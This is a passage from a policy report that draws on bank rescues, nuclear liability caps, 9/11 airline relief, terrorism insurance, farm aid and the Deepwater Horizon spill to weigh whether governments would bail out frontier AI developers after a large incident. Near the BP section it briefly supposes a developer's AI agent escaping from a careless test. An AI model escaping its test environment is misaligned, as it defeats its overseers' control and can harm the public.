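That difference matters more for safety than the average discount, which Morgan and Stiroh estimated at 0.32 percentage points, though the estimate was not statistically significant. A bank that borrows cheaply has an advantage over its rivals, but it still has a reason to be careful if taking more risk would raise its borrowing costs. After the testimony, lenders gave the unlisted banks a much stronger reason to be careful, but not the listed ones. Siegert and Willison therefore recommend that researchers pay more attention to how protection changes incentives than to the size of the subsidy.

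The list also affected competition, as the five-developer example would predict. A 1985 House study, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), said that banks outside the protected group would have more trouble attracting money. Banks later seem to have paid for protection. *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011) estimates that in mergers between 1991 and 2004, buyers paid at least $15 billion extra for deals that took them past the sizes commonly thought to guarantee protection. Buyers may have paid some of that premium for other advantages of size.

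Ennis and Malek (2005), in *Bank Risk of Failure and the Too-Big-to-Fail Policy*, called the evidence that protection made banks riskier inconclusive and noted that an influential result for 1983–91 had become much weaker with newer data. A few calm years may be weak evidence about a policy that pays out only in a crisis, but they also don't prove that the largest banks were taking excessive risks.

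### A stricter rule that held for small banks

In 1991 Congress required the FDIC to handle each bank failure in the way that cost its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lost money. The FDIC could do otherwise only to prevent wider damage to the financial system. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's had to recommend this exception, and the Treasury secretary had to approve it after consulting the president. Banks would then repay the extra cost through a special charge.

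The law led the FDIC to leave uninsured depositors unprotected more often. It did so in 19 per cent of bank failures and assisted rescues from 1986 to 1991, and in 62 per cent from 1992 to 1994. The government had begun to enforce its limit in most cases, even after years of bailing out depositors.

But no very large bank failed in those three years. Between 1986 and 1994, only 1 per cent of failed institutions had more than $5 billion in assets, yet they held 37 per cent of all the assets in failed institutions. A limit can therefore look reliable because it held in many failures, even though it was barely tested in the few that matter most. Frontier AI has so few small companies that a government could hardly build such a record, and the first failure might be the equivalent of Continental's.

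Regulators also tried being vague about which banks they would rescue. E. Gerald Corrigan, who ran the New York Federal Reserve Bank, proposed "constructive ambiguity", so that no bank could be sure of protection. L. William Seidman, who chaired the FDIC at the time, later wrote that regulators agreed to this, but market participants still knew the largest institutions would be saved.

### September 2008

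Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the clearest case of the government honoring a guarantee it had denied giving. Congress had created the two companies to support the mortgage market, and private shareholders owned them. Their bonds carried a statement that the United States did not guarantee them. Investors still lent to the companies at low rates because they assumed the government would step in. On September 7, 2008, regulators took control of both companies, and the Treasury promised enough capital to keep them solvent. It eventually put in about $190 billion, and bondholders got everything they were owed. The Treasury also took the right to buy 79.9 per cent of each company's common shares, and those shares became almost worthless for a time.

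Eight days later, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt after the government declined to rescue it. Lehman had never been on any list of covered firms, but investors had some reason to expect help because in March the Federal Reserve had helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank. Lehman's shareholders lost everything, and its creditors lost a great deal. Officials later said they had lacked the legal power to save Lehman because it did not have enough good collateral for a loan. Critics still dispute that claim.

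The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG) in return for a 79.9 per cent stake. AIG had sold banks around the world protection against losses on debt. Within weeks, Congress had authorised $700 billion for a wider programme, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and the Treasury was buying shares in banks across the country.

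The government's refusal to rescue Lehman changed lenders' expectations that other large banks would be rescued. Siegert and Willison cite a study of bond prices by Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, which found that large financial firms' borrowing costs fell relative to other firms' after the Bear Stearns rescue and rose after Lehman's bankruptcy. But the panic that followed the bankruptcy also made officials much more willing to pay to rescue the next company.

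Bank shares appear to fit this account. *Signals to the Market* (Joines 2010), an unpublished University of Notre Dame paper, looked at 626 banks and investment banks between September 15 and 25. Those it classed as too big to fail gained on the AIG rescue while smaller ones did not, and all groups gained when the Treasury announced its plan for TARP. This is weak evidence. The three events fell within five days of wild price swings, so their effects are hard to separate. Banks that AIG owed money to would also have gained from its rescue even if nobody had changed their mind about future bailouts.

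### The limits and lists that followed

Section 1101 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to prevent another rescue like AIG's. It barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to a single failing company and allowed only programmes with broad eligibility. Under the 2015 rule that implemented it, at least five institutions must be eligible, and the programme must not be designed to help failing firms. A loan programme for all five developers in the earlier example would meet the first requirement. Whether it met the second would depend on what officials said the programme was for.

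If investors had expected section 1101's limits to hold, shares in the largest banks should have fallen as it took shape. Allen, Cyree and colleagues (2018), in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act*, tested this on 55 banks, using events from the first bill in January 2010 to the final rule in November 2015. Shares in the largest banks hardly moved. When Congress changed the wording to allow only limited emergency lending, shares in 11 banks fell by more than chance would explain, and eight of those banks were in the sample's smallest size group.

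Allen and colleagues conclude that investors still expected the biggest banks to be saved. But five years of drafting gave investors time to absorb the change gradually, and an event study would miss a gradual response. Investors might also have believed the limit but not reacted to it because they expected the government to use some other tool.

Bond prices suggest that expectations did change. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) studied the American banks that regulators class as globally systemically important. They found that, for a given risk of insolvency, these banks' cost of borrowing from large investors was about 170 per cent higher after the financial crisis than before it. Investors' estimate of the chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses more than doubled, according to the ANU College of Business and Economics, where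 two of the three researchers work.

Doubling the chance of no bailout could be enough to change behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that lenders once put the chance of a bailout at 80 per cent. Doubling the chance of none, from 20 to 40 per cent, would lower the chance of a bailout to 60 per cent. In the earlier example, a developer's owners stopped paying for care once they thought a rescue was more than 75 per cent likely, so the same change in their own expectations would make them careful again. However, Berndt and colleagues' data ended in 2022, before the next large test.

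After 2008, governments also began to name important firms officially. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, published its first full list of global banks in November 2011. Several studies that Allen and colleagues review find little or no share-price reaction to the list, though one found that European institutions gained when regulators announced the method for choosing them. Investors who knew the method could probably work out most of the names. Banks on the list also had to hold more capital, and the cost to shareholders may have offset any gain from being marked as important.

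For companies other than banks, the burden of designation seems to have outweighed the benefit. Under Dodd-Frank, a council of American regulators designated four such companies for stricter supervision: AIG, General Electric's finance arm, and the insurers Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. Designation brought heavy obligations and no promise of money, unlike the unofficial list that banks had paid to join, which offered safety with no obligations. A government that makes AI developers accept inspections in return for cover should expect some of them to challenge their designation.

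### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion, and Signature Bank failed two days later. Most deposits at both banks were above the insurance limit, by then $250,000. Marketplace (2023) compared SVB with Continental Illinois, another bank with a narrow group of large depositors. On March 12 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used the 1991 law's exception to protect every depositor at the two banks. Shareholders and some bondholders got no protection. The FDIC later charged banks, mainly larger ones, about $16 billion to cover the cost.

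SVB had not been on the lists of the most important banks. In 2018 Congress had raised the threshold at which the strictest federal standards automatically applied from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and SVB had about $209 billion. Allen and colleagues' sample includes it among a handful of mid-sized banks added to the main group. In 2023 its customers included thousands of technology start-ups, which would have struggled to pay their staff that week. SVB's case is close to that of developer C, which the government leaves off its list and later finds it needs.

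The Dodd-Frank limit on loans to single companies held. The Federal Reserve opened a new lending programme to all banks with suitable collateral, as the law required. But the limit made little difference to SVB's depositors, because regulators could protect them under the 1991 exception instead.

On March 16 Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma asked Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen whether the government would also protect large depositors at small banks in his state. She replied that it would do so only if the two boards and the secretary, after consulting the president, found a risk to the whole system. The following week she told bankers that similar action might be warranted if smaller banks suffered runs that could spread.

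The government kept to that distinction at least once. When the First National Bank of Lindsay, in Oklahoma, failed in October 2024, depositors had about $7 million above the insurance limit, and the FDIC initially paid them only half of it. When First Republic, a much larger bank, failed in May 2023, its uninsured depositors lost nothing. Regulators did not need the exception there, because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank and took on all its deposits. The legal limit survived, but whether uninsured depositors lost money depended heavily on the bank's size and whether another bank wanted to buy it.

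### Who kept their money

The government repeatedly saved people who had lent money to these companies, but in most of the single-company cases the owners lost nearly everything.

| Company | Limit or policy beforehand | What the government did | What the owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental, 1984 | $100,000 of insurance | Protected all depositors and general creditors | Almost nothing |
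| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | No federal guarantee | Ensured that bondholders were repaid | About a fifth of the shares, nearly worthless for a time |
| Lehman, 2008 | None stated | Refused a rescue | Nothing |
| AIG, 2008 | None stated | Lent it enough to pay creditors | About a fifth |
| SVB and Signature, 2023 | $250,000 of insurance | Protected all depositors | Almost nothing |
| Lindsay, 2024 | $250,000 of insurance | Enforced the limit | Almost nothing |

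In the worked example, a rescue saved 80 per cent of the owners' $500 billion. If it left them with only 20 per cent, as AIG's roughly did, taking care would still be worth $12 billion a year to owners who were certain of a rescue, twice what it costs.

Owners did better when the government helped many companies at once. Under TARP, the Treasury bought preferred shares in the largest banks and left the existing owners in place. Siegert and Willison note that creditors received most of the benefit, but shareholders could also gain because their shares now had a chance to recover. This fits the theory that industry-wide rescues are the most dangerous for incentives, though it is also harder to say which owners deserved to lose when a crisis hits every bank.

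### Where AI developers differ from banks

Banks are unusually vulnerable to rumours because a depositor who suspects that others will withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, since the last in line may get nothing. In May 1984 Continental had to borrow $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve within two days of a news agency asking about rumours of bankruptcy. Hospitals that buy an AI developer's services do not keep their savings with it. If they left, the developer would lose revenue, and nervous lenders and suppliers might demand cash, but one hospital's departure would not use up money that belonged to another. Officials might therefore have more time to respond than they had with SVB.

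A guarantee is also a better remedy for a bank run than for an AI incident. Depositors who believe the government will pay have no reason to withdraw, so the promise can stop the run before much money is paid out. A promise to pay a developer's bills would keep its staff and computers in place, but it would not repair a model that an attacker had disabled.

The creditors would also be different. A bank's depositors are both its creditors and the customers officials most want to protect, so a single payment settles the bank's debt and protects its customers. After the $1 trillion incident, the developer's largest creditors would be the injured and bereaved, and paying them would not restore any hospital's systems. Past bank rescues offer little guidance on whether officials would put the victims or the systems first. They also do not settle whether lenders would charge a careless AI developer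 more, since lenders would have to judge the chance of an accident unlike any in their records.

American banks cannot use Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while its creditors decide whether to restructure it. Hetzel blames this gap for much of the too-big-to-fail policy, because it left regulators to choose between saving a large bank and closing it abruptly. An AI developer could use Chapter 11, so if Hetzel is right, officials would have a weaker reason to rescue it than they had to rescue Continental.

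But banks, unlike AI developers, have an agency whose job is to deal with their failure. Since 1987 the FDIC has been able to run a failed bank through a temporary replacement, called a bridge bank, while it looks for a buyer. Under Dodd-Frank the largest banks must give regulators a plan for their own rapid closure, and the Atlanta Fed notes that regulators can force a bank to sell businesses if its plan is not credible. No American agency has similar powers over AI developers, or has staff who could take over a frontier model.

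The FDIC can also recover its losses from the rest of the industry. After SVB and Signature failed, it could spread the cost over more than a hundred surviving banking groups. A government could not recover its losses this way after an incident that bankrupted every AI developer.

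## Nuclear, terrorism, farm and oil-spill programmes: whether their limits held

If an American nuclear reactor had a serious accident, the owners of every other reactor would have to help pay for it. The Price-Anderson Act fixes their shares in advance and leaves Congress to deal with any costs beyond them. Nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and oil spills resemble AI incidents more than bank runs do, because most of the people they harm never did business with the company involved.

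### Every reactor, and then Congress

Price-Anderson covers every commercial reactor in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the layers of money that would be available to the public after one accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the damaged site | $500m |
| Second | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158m for each | $15.0bn |
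| Surcharge | The same owners, 5 per cent more | $0.75bn |
| Above that | Whoever Congress chooses | Not fixed |

The first three rows total about $16.3 billion, and courts cannot make the industry pay more. In return, the reactor's owner takes on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, gives up most of its legal defences. The act also covers the contractors that run the government's nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion an accident, all of it public money. The government can fine these contractors for safety violations, which partly replaces the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

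Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, reproduced by OpenJurist, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners later repay to the Treasury with interest. A government could use the same method to pay victims of an AI incident quickly while still making developers pay, provided enough of them stayed in business to repay the advance.

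If claims exceed $16.3 billion, the statute commits Congress to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit, the president must send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one plan for paying everyone in full. Congress can tax reactor owners for the excess, so the owners cannot be sure that $16.3 billion is the most they will pay.

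The Supreme Court upheld Price-Anderson's liability cap in 1978, partly because of Congress's promise to the public. But a court could hardly force a later Congress to fund that promise. The Act therefore fixes what the industry owes but leaves any further compensation to be decided later.

The Fukushima accident involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A similar American accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the other reactor owners would pay once for each damaged reactor. Congress would have to decide who paid the remaining $42 billion or more.

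The nuclear industry's share of the cover has grown a great deal. In 1957 insurers covered the first $60 million and the government promised up to $500 million on top. A 1975 law added a charge of $2 million to $5 million on each large reactor, and by late 1982 there were enough reactors for this charge to replace the government's promise to large plants. *Senate Report 109-99*, written for the 2005 renewal, put the total limit at about $10.7 billion. Congress has extended the programme five times, most recently to 2065, so cover for a new industry has become close to permanent.

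The nuclear industry can raise this money because the owners of so many reactors share the bill. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, and one closed plant still belongs to the pool. To raise $15 billion, five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion, which the largest could afford. But a $1 trillion incident would require $200 billion from each. Reactor owners can also usually keep paying after someone else's accident, since a meltdown in Pennsylvania does not damage a plant in Georgia. Paying would be harder after a national shutdown like Japan's, because they would have no electricity to sell.

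Nuclear insurers also have decades of experience that AI insurers lack. An average nuclear site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover, or 0.3 per cent of the limit. Insurers told Trout they might charge an AI developer 6 to 10 per cent of the limit.

### What Three Mile Island cost

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 produced more claims than any other accident under the act. Insurers had $140 million available and gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total for claims and litigation at about $71 million, with the last case ending in 2003. If claims had exceeded the insurance, the law at the time would have charged operators of other reactors up to $5 million per reactor, as the court noted in *In Re Three Mile Island Litigation*.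 No American accident has exceeded the first layer, private insurance, so nobody knows whether Congress would respect the cap.

Price-Anderson did not pay to clean up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. GAO's *Greater Commitment Needed to Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, found the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, close to insolvency and unable to fund $600 million of cleanup work. The company had caused an accident, but 1.5 million customers still relied on it for electricity, so officials had a small version of the problem they would face in 2029.

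Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, proposed in July 1981 that the federal government pay $190 million of the remaining $760 million cleanup bill, with the rest coming from the company, its customers and insurers, two states and the utility industry. The Reagan administration instead offered $123 million for research connected with the accident. GAO's *Cleanup Costs* (1982) calculated that this would save the company only $66 million to $69 million, about 9 per cent of the bill, because much of the research was not part of the cleanup. *Reagan's TMI cleanup*, an article in the trade magazine *Electric Light & Power*, called the offer a trick because about $100 million of it was existing research money.

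The research programme was still a small rescue, and a law against bailouts would probably not have stopped it. GAO thought the research worthwhile anyway because it would make other plants safer. Energy Department officials also hoped that helping early would reduce the chance of the government having to take over the whole reactor. Officials could use the same reasoning to justify studying an AI developer's failed model at public expense.

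General Public Utilities survived, but its shareholders received no dividends for several years. The NRC then made owners insure against the cost of stabilising and decontaminating a damaged plant, which had nearly bankrupted the company. Each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion of this property insurance. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members. Trout describes how the institute got one utility's chief executive fired by taking its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC.

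In 1988, Congress changed some of the rules for lawsuits over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The new law applied retroactively and gave federal courts power to hear those lawsuits, according to an appeals court decision on FindLaw. Changing where residents could sue is a much smaller step than changing what the owners owed, but it shows that even a detailed statute did not settle everything beforehand.

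### The airlines in September 2001

On September 11, 2001, no American law limited how much an airline could owe people on the ground after hijackers crashed its plane. American Airlines and United Airlines each carried roughly $1.5 billion of liability insurance per aircraft, and the claims from New York could have been many times that. The government had also closed the airspace, so every airline was losing money.

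Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act ten days after the September 11 attacks, and President George W. Bush signed it the next day. Airlines got up to $5 billion in cash and access to $10 billion of loan guarantees. The act also limited their liability for the attacks to the amount of their insurance. Because Congress set this limit after the attacks, it rescued the airlines' owners as well as helping to keep planes flying.

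Victims could apply to the new September 11th Victim Compensation Fund if they gave up most of their rights to sue. The fund used public money and had no overall ceiling. It paid just over $7 billion to about 5,560 people, and around 97 per cent of the families of the dead chose it over the courts. Congress also limited the airlines' liability, though it could have created the fund without doing so. Without that limit, taxpayers might have recovered part of the fund's cost.

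In November 2001 Congress extended the liability limits to aircraft manufacturers, airports and companies with a property interest in the World Trade Center. It also limited New York City's liability to its insurance coverage or $350 million, whichever was greater. A year later it added some of the companies that had screened passengers. By then, most of the American companies and public bodies that victims might have sued had some protection.

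Part of the reason may be that a cap on one defendant makes the others more attractive to sue. If Congress limited an AI developer's liability after an incident, lawyers would have more reason to sue the cloud company that hosted the model and the software supplier that spread the damage. Those companies would then have a strong case for limiting their liability too.

By contrast, a board of officials examined each airline's application for a loan guarantee and could demand a stake in the company in return. The board guaranteed only about $1.6 billion of the $10 billion. In December 2002 it refused United, which filed for bankruptcy within days. United kept flying under court protection for about three years, and its old shareholders received nothing.

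The government helped every airline in September 2001 but let United, one of the largest, go bankrupt fifteen months later, and passengers did not lose the service. By then the emergency was over and officials had time to study United's business plan. The government might find it as easy to refuse an AI developer whose models were still working, but United's case is weaker evidence of how it would treat a developer whose hospital customers had already lost their systems.

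Compensation for victims kept growing. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for people made ill by dust and smoke, then in 2019 extended it to 2090 and authorised whatever money it would need.

### A temporary programme for terrorism

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, which halted construction and grounded aviation. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which was to last three years while insurers learned to price the risk.

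Every insurer that sells the main types of commercial property and liability policy must offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the losses without charging a premium in advance. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for those policies, and the government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that. Once losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything more.

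The Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. The amount it must recover depends on an industry threshold based on insurers' recent deductibles. Suppose the threshold is $50 billion, and an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses, of which the government pays $16 billion. The Treasury must then collect 140 per cent of its payment, or $22.4 billion. If losses were $100 billion and the government paid $70 billion, the Treasury would have to collect 140 per cent of only $20 billion, the difference between the threshold and the $30 billion that insurers had paid. That would be $28 billion, and officials could choose whether to recover more.

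The rule would therefore be strictest after a moderately large attack and would leave officials the most discretion after the worst ones. It also charges policyholders who had nothing to do with the losses. A surcharge on all AI developers would protect taxpayers but do little to make any one developer careful, unless careless developers paid more.

No attack has led to a federal payment under the terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury did not certify even the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. The $100 billion limit and the surcharge are therefore untested, but Congress has extended the programme's expiry date several times. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* (2026), from a trade association for insurance agents, lists renewals in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019.

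The current authorisation ends on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026), and the Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The bills differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026), and there was no sign of a final law by early December. An extension to 2034 would bring the programme, originally authorised for three years, to 32 years.

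Mike Flood, who sponsored the House bill, called it "must-pass" (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). One reason for the urgency is that lenders often require commercial buildings to have terrorism cover. When Congress let TRIA lapse for almost two weeks in January 2015, borrowers faced technical defaults and financing delays, according to BOMA International (2026), a property owners' lobby with an interest in making a lapse sound dangerous. Even so, developers have put up buildings with loans that assume the programme will continue, much as people build houses on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example.

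Congress did make the programme less generous. An insurer's deductible has risen from 7 per cent of premiums in 2003 to 20 per cent now, and the government's share of the remaining losses has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent. The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. A separate programme insured airlines against war and terrorism for thirteen years, until Congress ended it in December 2014, when private insurers were again willing to sell the cover. Frontier AI developers might depend on a public backstop for much longer if private cover stayed as small as it is today.

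### Crop insurance and the aid it was meant to replace

Since 1980 Congress has repeatedly tried to replace emergency payments to farmers with subsidised insurance, but it has kept voting for the payments. Farm aid is a poor guide to compensating third parties, though, because a failed harvest mostly hurts the farmer who planted it.

The 1980 law made crop insurance available for many more crops and counties. When drought struck in 1988, farmers had insured only about a quarter of the eligible land, and Congress voted more than $3 billion in aid. In 1994 Congress made basic cover almost free and required farmers to take it if they wanted other federal payments. Two years later it let them decline the cover if they waived their right to emergency crop aid. In 1998 Congress still voted aid that included uninsured farmers, on condition that they bought insurance for the next two years.

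Congress raised the insurance subsidies again in 2000. The government now pays roughly 60 per cent of farmers' premiums, and farmers insure most of the land planted with the major crops. Even this wide coverage did not end the emergency aid.

| Year of the losses | Emergency farm aid voted |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.4bn |
| 2018–19 | $4.5bn |
| 2020–21 | $10.0bn |
| 2022 | $3.7bn |
| 2023–24 | $20.8bn |

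This comes to about $41 billion for eight years of losses, on top of insurance subsidies. Some of it went to livestock farmers and to crops that were hard to insure, so not all of it was a second payment for insurable losses. The total excludes a further $10 billion that Congress approved in December 2024 because of low prices and high costs.

Farmers kept buying insurance despite emergency aid, contrary to what a simple account of charity hazard would predict, because the premium subsidies outweighed the prospect of free help. Congress also learned to favour insured farmers. The programme for 2017 losses guaranteed up to 65 per cent of the expected value of an uninsured farmer's crop, but up to 95 per cent for farmers with the most insurance. This resembles Philippon and Wang's proposal to give more help to the banks that come through a crisis best, although a farmer can buy insurance without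 farming any more carefully.

The earlier programmes' promises to limit payments mattered little once there were losses, which is a discouraging precedent for AI. Requiring AI developers to buy insurance could bring in inspectors and some private money, but it would not by itself keep Congress from paying for losses the policies didn't cover.

### Protection for approved products

The SAFETY Act of 2002, which Ball's certification scheme resembles, is closer to limited coverage. The Department of Homeland Security approves individual anti-terrorism products and services, and can limit a seller's liability to the insurance it requires the seller to buy. Sellers whose products pass a further review get a stronger defence, which victims can overcome only by showing the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in applying. The government promises no money to victims whose claims exceed the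 limit.

The act came closest to being tested after the October 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, where a gunman in a hotel killed dozens of people at a concert. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, had not won approval under the act, but its security contractor at the concert had. In 2018 MGM sued more than a thousand victims, asking courts to rule that the act protected it from their claims. The department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and whether the act applied without a declaration was in dispute. MGM settled for up to $800 million, most of it from insurers, before any court ruled.

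No court seems to have enforced the act's liability limits against victims of an attack, so we know only that the limits have lasted without being used. One problem with a list of approved AI developers, as MGM's lawsuit suggests, is that other companies may claim protection through them. A hospital group could argue that it owed its patients nothing because the AI agent that harmed them ran on a certified model.

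### BP paid more than the cap

In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limited the liability of BP, which operated the well, to $75 million for damages such as lost fishing income. The limit did not cover the cost of removing oil, and it did not apply at all if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules.

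BP soon said it would pay all legitimate claims, regardless of the cap. After meeting President Barack Obama in June, it agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund and suspended its dividend. The claims office financed by the fund paid people and businesses more than $6 billion, over 80 times the cap. BP's costs totalled about $65 billion, but much of that was for cleanup and penalties, which the cap did not cover.

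BP had reasons to pay besides political pressure. It could not count on the cap, and in 2014 a judge found it grossly negligent. It also wanted to keep drilling in American waters, which required the government's permission. It could afford the bill, since it was worth around $180 billion before the spill and paid over many years. A developer with $237 billion in cash could be pressed into paying $50 billion of claims in full, but not $1 trillion.

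Although the cap had hardly mattered in the disaster, it remained law. The House voted to abolish it in July 2010, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Regulators later raised the cap for inflation, to about $134 million in 2014.

In 2001 Congress limited the airlines' liability for the September 11 attacks, when many people saw the airlines as victims. In 2010 the public blamed BP for the oil spill. People might see an AI developer as a victim if foreign hackers stole its model and used it against power companies, but they would be more likely to blame the developer if its own agent escaped from a careless test, even if the damage were the same.

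### Which way the limits moved

The table separates the Three Mile Island cleanup from Price-Anderson, which did not cover it.

| Case | Whom it covered | Limit promised beforehand | What happened | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Every commercial reactor | Industry pays up to a cap, now $16.3bn, and Congress decides the rest | Largest accident cost insurers $71m | Industry pays more, cap untested |
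| Three Mile Island cleanup | Nobody | No federal money promised | Research funding saved the owner $66m–$69m | A little public help, then compulsory insurance |
| Airlines, 2001 | Nobody, then every airline | None | Cash, loans and liability limits within 11 days | Liability limits spread to other defendants, but United was refused a loan guarantee |
| Terrorism insurance | Insurers selling the main commercial policies | Three years, $100bn a year | No claims, four renewals | Longer programme, less generous terms |
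| Crop insurance | Farmers who buy it | Insurance to replace emergency aid | About $41bn of aid for 2017–24 losses | Aid also reached uninsured farmers |
| SAFETY Act | Approved products and services | Liability limited to required insurance | MGM settled for up to $800m before a ruling | Limit untested |
| *Deepwater Horizon* | Offshore operators | $75m for damages, with exceptions | BP paid billions in damages | Company paid more than the cap |

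## Political pressure after an AI incident

Congress might rescue an AI developer, as it did the airlines in 2001, or leave it to pay for the damage, as it did BP in 2010. The choice would depend partly on who asked for help on the developer's behalf. After the $1 trillion incident, the owners would want a rescue, but some of the first requests would probably come from hospitals that had lost their systems and cared little who owned the company.

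### Who would ask for what

Injured people and bereaved families would want money, and many would want someone punished. If the state paid them in full, they would have no financial reason to care whether the developer survived. If it paid them nothing, they might want the developer to stay in business, because its $237 billion would cover less than a quarter of their claims and only future profits could cover the rest. BP could pay for the oil spill over many years because it kept operating. Leaving victims unpaid could therefore lead some of them to support a rescue.

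Hospitals and payment firms would want more than compensation, because money alone would not restore a records system. They would press for whatever got the models running again soonest, which in the first week might well be a loan to the existing company. After that, they would have little reason to object if the company's old owners lost their entire investment.

Defence and intelligence agencies that used the models would want the same thing, and would also want to keep the technology and the engineers out of foreign hands. They would be well placed to ask for this. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force that President Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy, and a senior defence official, Emil Michael, is one of its three vice chairs (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). There is also a precedent for saving a company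 because the military needs it in the 1971 rescue of the aircraft maker Lockheed, which Leicht cites in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay on OpenAI's political strategy. But the Pentagon could not have bought Lockheed's aircraft from anyone else at short notice, whereas it might be able to switch to another developer's model.

Lenders and data-centre suppliers have a less obvious interest in how the state compensates victims. Suppose a developer with $237 billion in assets owes $1 trillion to victims and $200 billion to suppliers and landlords. In bankruptcy everyone gets about 20 cents on the dollar, so the suppliers and landlords get about $40 billion. That doesn't change if the state pays the victims and takes over their claims. But if the state pays the victims and drops the claims, the suppliers and landlords get their full $200 billion and the owners keep the remaining $37 billion.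 Suppliers could therefore campaign for generous victim compensation and quietly ask the government not to pursue the developer for the cost, which would be a rescue even though it might not look like one.

Electricity companies could join them. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, an opinion article in The Nation, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer criticise a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026. The bill would have utilities obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that data centres will repay the cost of new power lines and plants, but would not make the data centres pay upfront. If a developer failed and those assurances proved worth little, households could end up paying through their bills. Utilities would then have a popular argument for keeping the developer open.

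Shareholders would want the company itself saved. Now that Anthropic has gone public, its shareholders can include ordinary savers and pension funds. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports a senator's warning that the share offering could leave "Americans holding the bag" if the AI boom collapsed. The senator was criticizing the offering, but after an incident lobbyists could cite the same savers as a reason to help the company.

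If one developer failed alone, its rivals could take its customers, so they would have good reason to oppose a rescue. They would be more likely to support a law limiting every developer's liability. If the incident had disabled all developers, hardly anyone in the industry would object to public help.

The workers and foreign governments involved also differ from those in earlier rescues. Leicht notes that the carmakers saved in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, while OpenAI employs comparatively few, mostly in California. But OpenAI has made infrastructure deals with foreign governments, which might ask Washington to keep it in business.

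The table shows what each group would probably accept, assuming that only one developer has failed and that the state takes over the victims' claims.

| Group | Victims paid, developer closes | Victims paid, new owners run the models | Victims paid, old owners rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Yes | Yes | Yes, but many would be angry |
| Hospitals and payment firms | Only if they can switch quickly | Yes | Yes |
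| Defence and intelligence users | Only if they can switch quickly | Yes, if they trust the new owners | Yes |
| Lenders and suppliers | No | Partly, if the new owners keep their contracts | Yes |
| Shareholders | No | No | Yes |
| Rival developers | Yes | Perhaps | No, unless they get help too |

Compensating victims alone would satisfy few of these groups. Keeping the models running under new owners would satisfy the customers and the military as well, leaving only shareholders and some creditors to argue for a rescue. They would find it much harder to win public sympathy without the hospitals arguing alongside them.

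### What voters reward

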